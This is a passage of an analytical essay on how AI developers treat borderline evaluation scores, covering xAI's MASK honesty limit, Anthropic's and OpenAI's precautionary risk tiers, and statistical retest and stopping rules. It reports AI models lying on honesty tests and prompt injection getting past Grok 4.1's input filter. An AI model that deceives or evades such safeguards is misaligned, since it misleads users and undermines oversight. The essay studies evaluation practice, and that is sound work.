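xAI said the coding model's MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also suggested that the results were partly due to its safety training, which teaches the model to answer every request that shows no clear intent to do something prohibited. The first reason might be sensible under a standard. But the framework, which xAI had published six days earlier, made no exception to the limit for coding models, and the same card acknowledges that people could use Grok Code Fast 1 for general chat.

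xAI said Grok 4 Fast was noticeably more dishonest with reasoning off. It advised developers whose applications depended on truthfulness to leave reasoning on and add an instruction to be honest.

These releases count both for and against strict cutoffs. Because xAI had published a number, anyone who compared two of its documents could see that the models were over the limit. With a limit such as "acceptably honest", a critic could only have disputed xAI's opinion. Yet the number didn't stop either release, since only xAI could enforce it. Grok 4.1's borderline score caused no visible difficulty, and xAI released the model, as the limit allowed.

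### Choices that the number left open

A rule removes discretion only if it also specifies how to measure the score. xAI's limit left several measurement choices open, and some of them affected the score far more than chance did.

One influence on the score was the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. xAI had measured Grok 4's 43% with a prompt that told the model to be honest, but the prompt it deployed with Grok 4 Fast did not. When xAI added a few sentences asking for truthful answers, Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without it. The drop with reasoning is about 16 times the standard error of the original score. With the added sentences, the version with reasoning would have been far below the limit, while the version without reasoning would still have been over it.

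The framework's limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted questions had a similar gap, because xAI had not specified whether it applied under attack. xAI reported that Grok 4.1's input filter, which blocks dangerous requests before the model sees them, missed 3% of restricted biology questions and 0% of restricted chemistry questions. When the testers added prompt injection, which inserts instructions meant to override the safeguards, the filter missed 20% in biology and 12% in chemistry. These are not quite the answer rates that the framework limits, because the model may still refuse a question that gets past the filter. But on these figures, whether the limit applies under attack could decide the result.

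Outsiders can also be misled about the score itself. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier model cards had reported refusal results for English prompts only, although the test covers six languages. Those cards listed answer rates of 0.00 for harmful requests, while the corrected test gave 0.07 for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 0.05 without. xAI deserves credit for disclosing the mistake, since readers could not have found it by comparing the published numbers with a limit.

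A strict cutoff therefore needs a more detailed definition than xAI wrote. It would have to specify the test version, the system prompt, the mode, the number of runs and how to round scores. For a model with several modes, it would also have to say whether every mode must pass. A developer that fixes all of this in advance has much less room to choose the favorable reading afterwards.

### Changing the test after a near miss

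The limit was still in force six weeks after the Grok 4.1 card, when xAI (2025) repeated it in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* on 30 December. xAI wrote this successor to the August document to comply with California's SB 53. The company also reserved the right to revise its list of tests as better ones appeared.

The next score came from a different test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card*, dated 7 April 2026, reported a rate of 0.27 on "a modified version" of MASK and did not describe the modification. It listed 0.43 for Grok 4, the same figure as in August 2025, so xAI had probably not retested Grok 4 on the new version. The table left out Grok 4.1, whose score of 0.49 was more recent. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 was significantly more honest than Grok 4, possibly because it followed instructions better. The two scores can't establish this if they come from different tests,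 though it may be true, particularly as xAI had begun penalising deception and other harmful tendencies during training. xAI gave no score for the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because MASK's prompts interfered with the copies' own instructions.

xAI (2026) then dropped the limit on MASK in the framework it brought into effect on 30 June, which contains no numerical limits on a model's behavior. xAI now promises to judge whether each risk is acceptable with "a margin of security", and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

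Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) introduced a test called MASK-Rectified, on which Grok 4.5 had a dishonesty rate of 0.67%. The new version no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. xAI described the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the rate rose to 1.90%. This is a corrected figure, which xAI issued on 17 August, five days after the date of the original card. The card's list of changes does not give the earlier value.

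This history can fairly be read in xAI's favor. A model that promises mammoths as an eager zoo employee may be playing a role its instructions gave it, and a test that counts this as deception measures the wrong thing. Developers should repair faulty tests, as OpenAI did when it retired its protein and DNA tests. The timing also doesn't clearly suggest that xAI changed the test in reaction to Grok 4.1, which passed. xAI renewed the limit after publishing that model's score, and earlier scores well over the limit hadn't led it to change the test.

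Whatever xAI's reasons for the changes, they can be read in a more worrying way. In November 2025, a Grok model could fail a published honesty test, and one came within a point of failing. By July 2026, no score on the test counted as failing. Keeping the old limit of one half would have made little difference on the new version, because a model would have to lie about 26 times as often as Grok 4.6 to reach it. xAI's cards give no MASK-Rectified score for Grok 4 or Grok 4.1, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 49% to below 1% came from more honest models and how much from the new grading.

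Readers can't work out an interval for the new scores either, because xAI hasn't stated how many questions or runs produced them. A single pass through 1,000 questions can only produce multiples of 0.1%, so the 0.67% must come from some other design. Readers now also can't check xAI's claim that Grok 4.6 scores below its framework's safety thresholds for knowledge useful in biological and chemical weapons, because the public framework doesn't give those thresholds as numbers.

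A developer can correct a test and still apply a strict cutoff, but it needs to run at least a few earlier models on both versions, publish the results, and adjust the cutoff to match. Suppose, with invented figures, that removing role-play had lowered Grok 4's rate from 43% to 2% and Grok Code Fast 1's from 71.9% to 6%. A cutoff of 50% would then pass almost any model, while one of about 3% would still pass Grok 4 and fail Grok Code Fast 1. If the correction had instead lowered both models to the same rate, that would suggest the old test had failed Grok Code Fast 1 for role-playing, and the developer would have good reason to set a new cutoff.

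The developer should also announce the new test and cutoff before it scores the next model. Otherwise, people outside the company can't tell whether it fixed a flawed test or looked for an easier one.

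## The case for rounding up

Rounding up shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must show that the lower tier is right before using its safeguards. Whether this is sensible depends on how likely the model is to belong in the higher tier, and on how much worse a missing safeguard is than an unnecessary one.

### Weighing the two losses

Let p be the chance, given everything the developer knows, that the model's true score is at or above the cutoff. L_under is the cost of missing safeguards, and L_over is the cost of needless ones. If the developer chooses the lower tier, the expected loss is p × L_under. If it chooses the higher tier, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L_over. The higher tier is the better choice when

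p > L_over / (L_over + L_under)

If omitting needed safeguards is as harmful as adding needless ones, the trigger is a 50% chance that the model needs safeguards, and the developer should follow the score. If omitting them is 20 times as harmful, the trigger is 1/21, or about 5%.

A model that solves 18 of 40 tasks on a test with a 50% cutoff has about a 27% chance of a true rate at or above the cutoff. A developer that rounds up whenever this chance is at least 5% would therefore round up this model, along with any other below the cutoff that solved 15 or more tasks. A model with a true rate of 55% would then end up in too low a tier about 1% of the time, compared with 21% under the strict cutoff. But a model with a true rate of 40% would get needless safeguards 68% of the time instead of 13%. A longer test makes this second error much rarer. With 400 tasks, the developer would round up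 from 184 correct answers, and a model with a true rate of 40% would get that many less than 1% of the time.

The table shows how far below a cutoff of 50% a score has to be before the developer should choose the lower tier. It assumes that the tasks are unrelated and that all true rates were equally likely before the test.

| Cost of missing safeguards, relative to needless ones | Trigger | Distance in standard errors | Distance with 40 tasks | Distance with 400 tasks |
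|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 times | 17% | 1.0 | 8 points | 2.4 points |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 1.7 | 13 points | 4.2 points |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 2.3 | 18 points | 5.8 points |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 3.1 | 24 points | 7.7 points |

No one can precisely estimate the harm from a pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks, but a rough ratio is often enough. Raising the ratio from 20 to 100 moves the line on a 40-task test by only 5 points.

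L_under should include only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they would stop half of it, a ratio of 20 falls to 10 and the trigger rises to 9%. The formula also treats every model over the cutoff as equally dangerous, but a model just over it is barely more dangerous than one just under it. So a developer that has precisely measured a model near the cutoff loses little by choosing the wrong tier. Rounding up helps most when the evidence is too thin to rule out a true score far above the cutoff.

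Errors in these tests also tend to understate a model's abilities. OpenAI treats its results as lower bounds, because better prompts, extra training or longer runs might bring out abilities that its testers missed. The true p is therefore higher than an estimate based on the score alone.

Developers who round up say that they "cannot rule out" the higher tier, but they don't publish a probability or a cost ratio. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". If ruling out a tier required certainty, no developer could ever do it, because every finite test leaves some chance that the true score is over the line. Developers must therefore accept some probability of being wrong,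 and two companies could use the same phrase even if one rounds up at a 1% chance and the other at 30%.

### Claude Opus 4 and the bioweapons trial

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) tier, although it had not established that the model needed them. At the time, this tier was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

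Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from harder, more realistic rule-in tests. A low score on a rule-out test shows that a model is below a threshold, while a high score on a rule-in test shows that it has crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, because Anthropic wanted to compare its models with the most accessible alternative. The other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on how well they covered the key steps.

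Anthropic calculated the uplift by dividing the average score with the model by the average score without it. Its threat analysis suggested that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would add significant risk. The control group averaged 25% ± 13% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%, for an uplift of 2.53. A strict 2.8 cutoff would have cleared Opus 4 on this trial, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

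With groups this small, the caution was reasonable. If the control group had averaged 22% rather than 25%, the same Opus 4 scores would have given an uplift of 2.86, above the 2.8 cutoff. If the ± figures are 95% intervals, a rough bell-curve calculation gives an interval of about 1.6 to 5.4 for the uplift and a 36% chance that the true uplift was above the cutoff. That chance is about 29% if the figures are standard deviations across participants, and 43% if they are standard errors. Even at 29%, Anthropic was right to round up if missing safeguards would do more than about two and a half times as much harm as needless ones.

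Results on the other biology tests were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic set a rule-out line at 50% and a rule-in line at 80%, and scores between them called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. It did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about bioweapons, one fewer than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 and far short of the cutoff of 27. Deloitte's specialists saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

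Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, although not all of its results were clearly safe. Its uplift was 1.70, and if the ± figures are 95% intervals, the chance of a true uplift above 2.8 was about 7%. The trial also used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. On the virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, and neither score ruled out the danger. Anthropic noted that the model was below the rule-in line, but that is a much weaker standard. Deloitte found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4, which may have justified the decision overall. Still, a developer that had to rule out the higher tier on every test would have rounded up both Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

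Anthropic had also made part of the decision before it saw these scores. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to protect its next most advanced model at the higher level, even if it had not yet determined that this was necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they became mandatory and to start improving them through use. This preparation made rounding up much easier than it would have been for a developer that got a borderline score with no safeguards ready.

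### ChatGPT agent and the sum of small steps

Two months later, OpenAI rounded up ChatGPT agent, although no single result was close to a decisive cutoff. The model could research a question on the web, operate a browser and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats it as High in biology while stating that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

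Many of the agent's scores were unremarkable. On 350 virology questions, it did no better than OpenAI's earlier models. It scored higher than they did at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, but below the median expert's 42%. On questions about practical knowledge that few people have without laboratory experience, it beat a strong individual expert's score of 63% but not the experts' consensus score of 80%.

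Outside testers saw a bigger difference. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, chose ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature and that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. A model no better than o3 would get at least four right about 5% of the time, so the result was suggestive at most. OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and others with laboratory experience, but found mistakes that could set back even semi-experienced people by months.

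OpenAI rounded up because its previous models were already "on the cusp" of the High tier, and a series of small gains could carry a model over the line without any one of them looking important. For example, suppose each new model scores 2 points higher than the last on a test of 400 unrelated tasks. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 3.5 points, so no single step would stand out from chance. After five steps, the gain would be 10 points, or nearly three standard errors. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor could cross a threshold without noticing.

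In Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), an OpenAI researcher acknowledged doubt about the agent's abilities but argued that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". This is the expected-loss argument. He claimed only that the chance of danger was too high to ignore, not that the model was probably dangerous.

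### Astra's twenty-five days of doubt

OpenAI rounded Astra up to the Critical tier for cyberattacks before settling whether the model belonged there. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations, it concluded that it could not rule out that tier. It announced this and the partial pause in its internal work the next day, while the evidence was still preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI said it had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra met the threshold. It didn't date the individual tests, so some may have been run before the first announcement.

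Some of the new evidence addressed the suspicion that Astra had seen some of ExploitBench's flaws in training. OpenAI described one case in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw in the task, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra still took control of the target software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered two previously unknown flaws.

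Under the supervision of OpenAI's experts, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

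The outside lab Irregular gave both models 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, a difference of more than five standard errors. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, but zero successes in seven attempts is consistent with a success rate as high as 41%, the upper end of the exact 95% interval.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical tier for cyberattacks. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the rating. If OpenAI had waited for conclusive evidence before acting, it would have used Astra internally for 25 days with less protection than it later decided the model needed.

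### The burden on legitimate users

The burden that needless safeguards place on legitimate users varies a lot. For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic considered some false alarms inevitable, but expected them to affect little traffic. It also expected the classifiers to need a moderate amount of extra computing power. Vetted organisations could get exemptions.

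In biology, the burden on Astra's users also seems fairly small. OpenAI reports that the safeguarded model allowed 95.3% of the harmless biology requests in SecureBio's tests. GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 99%, but it also refused fewer of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused.

Cyber safeguards block more legitimate work because attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. Defenders often write a small working attack to confirm that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. Astra completed 92% of such tasks for vetted users of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme, but only 2.4% under the standard safeguards that would apply to other security teams.

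These losses weaken the case for a very low trigger, but they don't refute the expected-loss rule, because they count toward L_over. If slower defence makes applying needless cyber safeguards a third as harmful as failing to apply needed ones, the trigger is 25% instead of 5%. A developer can lower the trigger again by making its safeguards more precise and exempting more legitimate users.

### When the higher tier becomes the default

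As models improve, developers will find it harder to rule out the higher tier for any of them. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary rating in biology that it had given ChatGPT agent, with almost the same explanation. It later treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in both biology and cybersecurity, the first Instant model it had treated this way.

Easy tests contribute to this. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge have quickly become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests can't distinguish between them. Anthropic's Opus 4, for example, beat the expert average on a virology test, but so had Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released at the lower tier.

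The scoring method can also put a model above a cutoff. Astra scored above OpenAI's High cutoffs on three of four biology tests, but on one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Astra answered 63% of that test's 60 questions correctly, below the 80% cutoff, and counting its refusals as correct raised the score to 90%. OpenAI does this to avoid underestimating a model that knows an answer but won't give it. However, it also means that training a model to refuse dangerous questions more often makes it look more dangerous, and OpenAI attributes some large jumps in its scores mostly to such training. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse would avoid this problem, as OpenAI did for several of its Critical-tier tests.

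If models really are becoming more dangerous, most new ones should get the higher tier's safeguards. Much of the cost is in developing those safeguards, which later models can reuse. But a tier that includes every model no longer helps identify the dangerous ones, and the difficult decisions move up to the next tier, where a mistake in either direction is more serious. Anthropic has already reported that it is getting harder to rule out that its models have reached one of its thresholds for AI research.

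### Ratings that stay provisional

The companies reversed none of the three ratings. OpenAI confirmed its rating for Astra but left its precautionary biology rating unresolved, and Anthropic did the same with its rating for Opus 4. Nearly fourteen months after launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still treating its newest model as High in biology as a precaution, and wrote that laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion.

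When Anthropic released Opus 4, it was still studying whether the model needed ASL-3 and said it might return to the lower tier. Anthropic's history of its policy, which runs to May 2026, records no answer. Instead, the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. A summary of its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where models pass the readily available tests but the evidence is too weak to make a strong public case that the risk is high. According to the notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, the new policy no longer uses AI Safety Levels for capability thresholds and puts less emphasis on ruling them in or out.

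Critics can fairly argue that rounding up weakens a developer's incentive to find out which tier is correct. Once a developer has rounded up, proof that the lower tier was right would save it L_over, and the chance of that result is 1 − p. A conclusive study is therefore worth at most (1 − p) × L_over to the developer. The less burdensome the safeguards are, the less reason it has to run the study. OpenAI had more reason to investigate further with Astra than with biology, because it had work on hold and a launch to prepare, and it could test the model directly on real software within days. In the biology case, the safeguards were already running, and a realistic study would need people doing laboratory work.

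Not knowing what a model can do may matter little to its developer but harm others. Governments and competitors would benefit from knowing whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, even if its developer has already protected it. They could pay for studies to find out, or governments could require developers to retest within a set time after rounding up.

An unresolved rating can also make it unclear which commitments apply to a company. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, including its early-warning tests, by the time it reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 came out, Anthropic had published general thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests. The company told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. A commenter on a forum repost of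 the article wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept even the old promise, because it was only treating Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3. A framework can prevent this confusion by stating that a provisional rating carries all the duties of a confirmed one.

### Safeguards that do not exist yet

Rounding up is practical only if the developer already has the higher tier's safeguards or can build them quickly. Otherwise, it means stopping work on the model, and L_over grows from the loss caused by some filters and delays to the value of the whole model. OpenAI could pause part of its work on Astra and strengthen its security within weeks. A small company might not be able to do that, and at a high enough tier perhaps no company could. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports Anthropic's concern that it might be unable to meet the requirements of its higher safety levels on its own.

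A developer in this position may be tempted to weaken the safeguards until it can meet them. On 14 May 2025, shortly before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, to exclude other sophisticated insiders as well. Anthropic called the revision minor, and the remaining protections were stronger than those of the lower tier. But the timing makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much of the originally promised protection Opus 4 received.

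The expected benefit of rounding up depends on the safeguards the developer puts in place, so a higher label with weak ones may be worth little more than the lower label. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of that model's system card, complained that OpenAI hadn't said whether it met its own security standard for the High tier, and that the standard's vague wording would make such a claim almost impossible for outsiders to check.

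GovAI says of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite that admitting constraints is better, on balance, than keeping commitments a company won't follow. This favors promising to round up only where a developer can realistically provide the safeguards, and planning separately for the tiers beyond that. It also favors starting preparations early, as Anthropic did before Opus 4. OpenAI is now also preparing early for the Critical tier in biology, which Astra has not reached. It is developing four detailed threat scenarios, and its two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts helped it expand the list of safeguards it is considering for future models.

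## The case for testing again

A developer that places a borderline model in the higher risk tier pays for safeguards the model may not need. It can also pay to test again and reduce the uncertainty, which often costs less when the score is near a cutoff.

The earlier model that solved 18 of 40 tasks has a 27% chance of belonging over the 50% cutoff. If missing safeguards are 20 times as harmful as needless ones, the developer rounds up, at an expected loss of 0.73 × L_over. If it first gives the model 360 new tasks and applies the same rule to all 400 results, the expected loss falls to roughly 0.26 × L_over, including the small risk of clearing a dangerous model. The extra tasks are worth buying if they cost less than about half as much as needless safeguards.

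The benefits of testing again usually outweigh the costs. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, estimates that computing for a single task in some agent benchmarks costs hundreds of dollars. At $300 each, 360 tasks would cost $108,000, which is far less than the cost of pausing work on a leading model for weeks. Trials with human participants are slower and more expensive to repeat.

Developers already test more closely near a threshold, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*. They may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first results come close to an area of concern.

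### Four kinds of repetition

People use the word "replication" for four different activities, and each removes a different error.

| What the tester repeats | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions | Run-to-run variance | The luck of which questions are on the test |
| The same kind of test with new questions | Run-to-run variance and the luck of the questions | Flaws in the test's design or grading |
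| A different test of the same ability | Flaws peculiar to one test | Weak prompting or tools common to both tests |
| The developer's work, by an outside body | The developer's own mistakes and convenient choices | Flaws in any test the outside body reuses |

Rerunning the same questions is the easiest way to test again, but it helps only for the first few runs. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Seah, Zheng and colleagues report how government institutes had two models attempt hacking tasks ten times each. Of the 79 tasks in the Intercode set, one model solved 57% in some attempts but not others, and the other model did so for 49%. A single run was clearly not enough, but the uncertainty in the success rate levelled off after the first five attempts.

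New tasks help more than reruns, but a developer that uses all its tasks in the first round can only rerun them if the result is borderline. Developers should therefore hold some tasks back.

A different test can expose a problem that no number of reruns would show. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reproduced the score that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported for its model on a set of graduate-level science questions. On a public software test, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%. The model appeared to be about two months behind the leaders on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, and about eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not have picked them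 for their results. Some of the gap may still reflect real differences between the skills tested.

An outside body may use a worse test setup than the developer's. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), maths scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt the developer had supplied. An outsider who didn't know about such a prompt would underestimate the model, which is the unsafe kind of error on a test of dangerous abilities. CAISI guards against this by first reproducing some of the developer's published scores.

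*International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a similar precaution, in which testers from the UK, Australia and the EU ran the same baseline before varying the settings. One change of prompt lowered a model's Intercode score from 56.5% to 50.8%, enough to move it below a cutoff of 55%. Outside bodies also make mistakes. The full report finds that higher temperatures hurt Model E, but the summary attributes the decline to Model F.

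### How a retest rule leans

A developer that tests a model twice needs a rule for combining the two results. Suppose the model's true score is exactly at the cutoff and the tests are independent. Ignoring ties, the model scores over the cutoff on a single test 50% of the time. If the developer acts only when both results are over the cutoff, the chance that it acts is ½ × ½, or 25%. If one result over the cutoff is enough, the chance is 1 − ¼, or 75%.

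The rule "confirm before acting" therefore favors the lower tier, and "confirm before clearing" favors the higher one, though both sound like ordinary care. The table shows how often each rule puts a model in the higher tier, assuming normally distributed errors and two tests of equal size.

| True score | One test | Both must be over | Either is enough | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
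| 1 standard error below the cutoff | 16% | 2.5% | 29% | 8% |
| At the cutoff | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 1 standard error above | 84% | 71% | 97% | 92% |

Requiring two results over the cutoff makes a dangerous model more likely to be placed in too low a tier. A model one standard error above the cutoff is placed too low 16% of the time with one test and 29% of the time with the confirmation rule, despite twice the testing. Averaging the two results halves the single-test error rate in both directions. A developer should average unless it wants one kind of error to be less likely than the other, in which case it should guard against the more harmful one.

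A rule can also favor one tier without anyone having chosen that. If a team reruns only the scores that would put a model in the higher tier and goes by the latest result, a model needs two such scores to enter that tier. In practice, the team is requiring confirmation before it acts, whatever its written policy says.

These figures change when both tests use the same questions, because the luck of the question draw is then in both results. If r is the share of a single run's variance that comes from the questions, the chance that a model at the cutoff scores over it twice is

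¼ + arcsin(r) / 2π

In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, the questions account for one third of the variance (r = 1/3), so the 25% becomes 30% and the 75% becomes 70%. For the stronger agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' data, they account for three quarters, and the figures become 38% and 62%. Reusing the same questions makes a retest rule less biased toward one side of the cutoff, but only because the second result adds less information, since it mostly repeats the effect of which questions the developer drew.

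### Stopping when the answer is welcome

Retesting does harm when the developer uses the results to decide when to stop. In the crudest version, the developer keeps testing until a score falls below the cutoff, then reports only that score. A model whose true score is exactly at the cutoff has a 97% chance of scoring below it at least once in five independent tests.

In the subtler version, the developer keeps all the data but adds tasks in batches, recomputes the usual 95% interval after each batch, and stops once the interval excludes the cutoff. The final table of scores would look normal. For a model exactly at the cutoff, the interval should exclude the cutoff 5% of the time, but with this procedure it does so 14% of the time with five equal batches and 19% with ten. If the developer keeps adding tasks indefinitely, the interval is certain to exclude the cutoff eventually.

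Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, recommend a method long used in clinical trials. The tester fixes the number of checks in advance and applies a stricter standard at each. With five checks, the interval has to extend 2.41 standard errors either side of the score instead of 1.96, which brings the total error rate back to 5%. One of their stopping rules suits risk tiers because it ends testing once the tester can be confident that the model is above or below a set threshold.

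The Frontier Model Forum notes that registering a method in advance may sometimes be undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. That is a fair argument for letting developers repair a broken task, but it hardly justifies leaving the stopping rule open, since a developer can set the number of checks in advance and still publish any repairs it makes.

Another fix is to stop testing once the estimate is precise enough, whatever the score is. Pilditch, who works at the UK institute, built a tool that does this. In nine trials of about 2,000 attempts each, it would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% while changing the scores by an average of 0.6 points. The largest change was 2.2 points, which is harmless in most uses but enough to move a borderline model across a cutoff. Scores in the middle of the scale generally needed the most attempts.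 Pilditch compared each shortened run with a full run on the same 200 or so questions, so the savings don't show that 200 questions are enough.

### Wald's two boundaries

The statistician Abraham Wald published a method in 1945 that allows a check after every single task. It is called the sequential probability ratio test. The developer first picks one success rate clearly below the cutoff and one clearly above it, say 40% and 60% for a cutoff of 50%. It also picks two error rates: α, the chance of putting a 40% model in the higher tier, and β, the chance of clearing a 60% model. After each task it computes how much more probable the results so far would be at 60% than at 40%, and takes the logarithm. It stops when this total reaches either boundary:

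upper boundary = ln((1 − β) / α)

lower boundary = ln(β / (1 − α))

With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are +2.94 and −2.94. Each solved task adds ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and each failed task subtracts the same amount. An evaluator can apply the rule by hand, stopping when solved tasks outnumber failed ones by eight, or the reverse.

| Tasks so far | Solved | Failed | Running total | Decision |
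|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Continue |
| 20 | 8 | 12 | −1.62 | Continue |
| 30 | 12 | 18 | −2.43 | Continue |
| 36 | 14 | 22 | −3.24 | Lower tier |

Sequential testing saves the most tasks when a model is far from the cutoff. A model with a true rate of 30% needs only 20 tasks on average, and one at 40% needs 37. A fixed-length test would need about 75 for the same error rate as the sequential test at 40%. But a model exactly at the cutoff needs 64 on average, and about 7% of such runs would still be going after 150. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, also warns that a tester may need almost the whole benchmark when a comparison is close.

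Choosing 40% and 60% also means that the developer accepts either tier for a model in between. A stricter developer could use 45% and 55%, but would then need a lead of 15 tasks rather than eight, and testing a model at the cutoff would take 225 tasks on average.

Wald's method lets the developer state openly which mistake it more wants to avoid. If clearing a dangerous model is the worse mistake, the developer might set the chance of that mistake (β) at 1% and the chance of wrongly placing a safer model in the higher tier (α) at 10%. The model then enters the higher tier once it has solved six more tasks than it has failed, and the lower tier only once it has failed 12 more than it has solved. A model exactly at the cutoff would land in the higher tier two thirds of the time. These figures assume that the tasks are unrelated and given in random order.

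Newer methods replace the two chosen rates with an interval that remains valid however often the tester checks the results. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples answers until the interval lies entirely above or below a limit on errors, which is the form of test an acceptance limit needs. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the idea to failures nobody has seen yet, and ends testing when the chance of encountering a new one is provably low enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets the auditor choose each case based on earlier results, and sometimes needs only 20 observations.

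Intervals that allow this freedom are wider. After 200 successes in 400 tasks, the usual 95% interval extends 4.9 points on either side of the score, while a common interval of the newer kind extends 8.4 points.

### Confirmation in medicine

Doctors have written retest rules for borderline results, including one for diabetes. *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025), part of the American Diabetes Association's standards for 2026, sets several cutoffs. They include 6.5% on the A1C test, which reflects average blood sugar over two to three months, and 126 mg/dL for fasting blood sugar. Diagnosis requires two abnormal results, either from the same test on two occasions or from two different tests, unless the patient has a very high reading together with classic symptoms or a blood sugar crisis.

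If two different tests give conflicting results, a doctor repeats the one that was over its cutoff and bases the diagnosis on the second result. If a result is close to the cutoff, the doctor tests again in three to six months.

How strongly this procedure is biased against a diagnosis depends on how many tests the doctor orders first. If a patient is exactly at the cutoff on both tests and the tests' errors are independent, a doctor who orders one test and repeats it if it is high will diagnose diabetes 25% of the time. A doctor who orders both tests at once will find both high 25% of the time and exactly one high 50% of the time. Repeating the high test in the second case adds another 25%, for a total of 50%. The second doctor's procedure therefore has no bias, though both doctors follow the same standards.

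AI developers shouldn't copy the first doctor, because diabetes usually leaves time for another appointment, whereas a developer can't recall a stolen model. The diabetes standards are still useful because they specify which result to repeat and which one determines the diagnosis. Their exemption for obvious cases also applies to AI, since a second multiple-choice test adds little once experts have watched a model break into a hardened system.

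### Who can repeat a developer's tests

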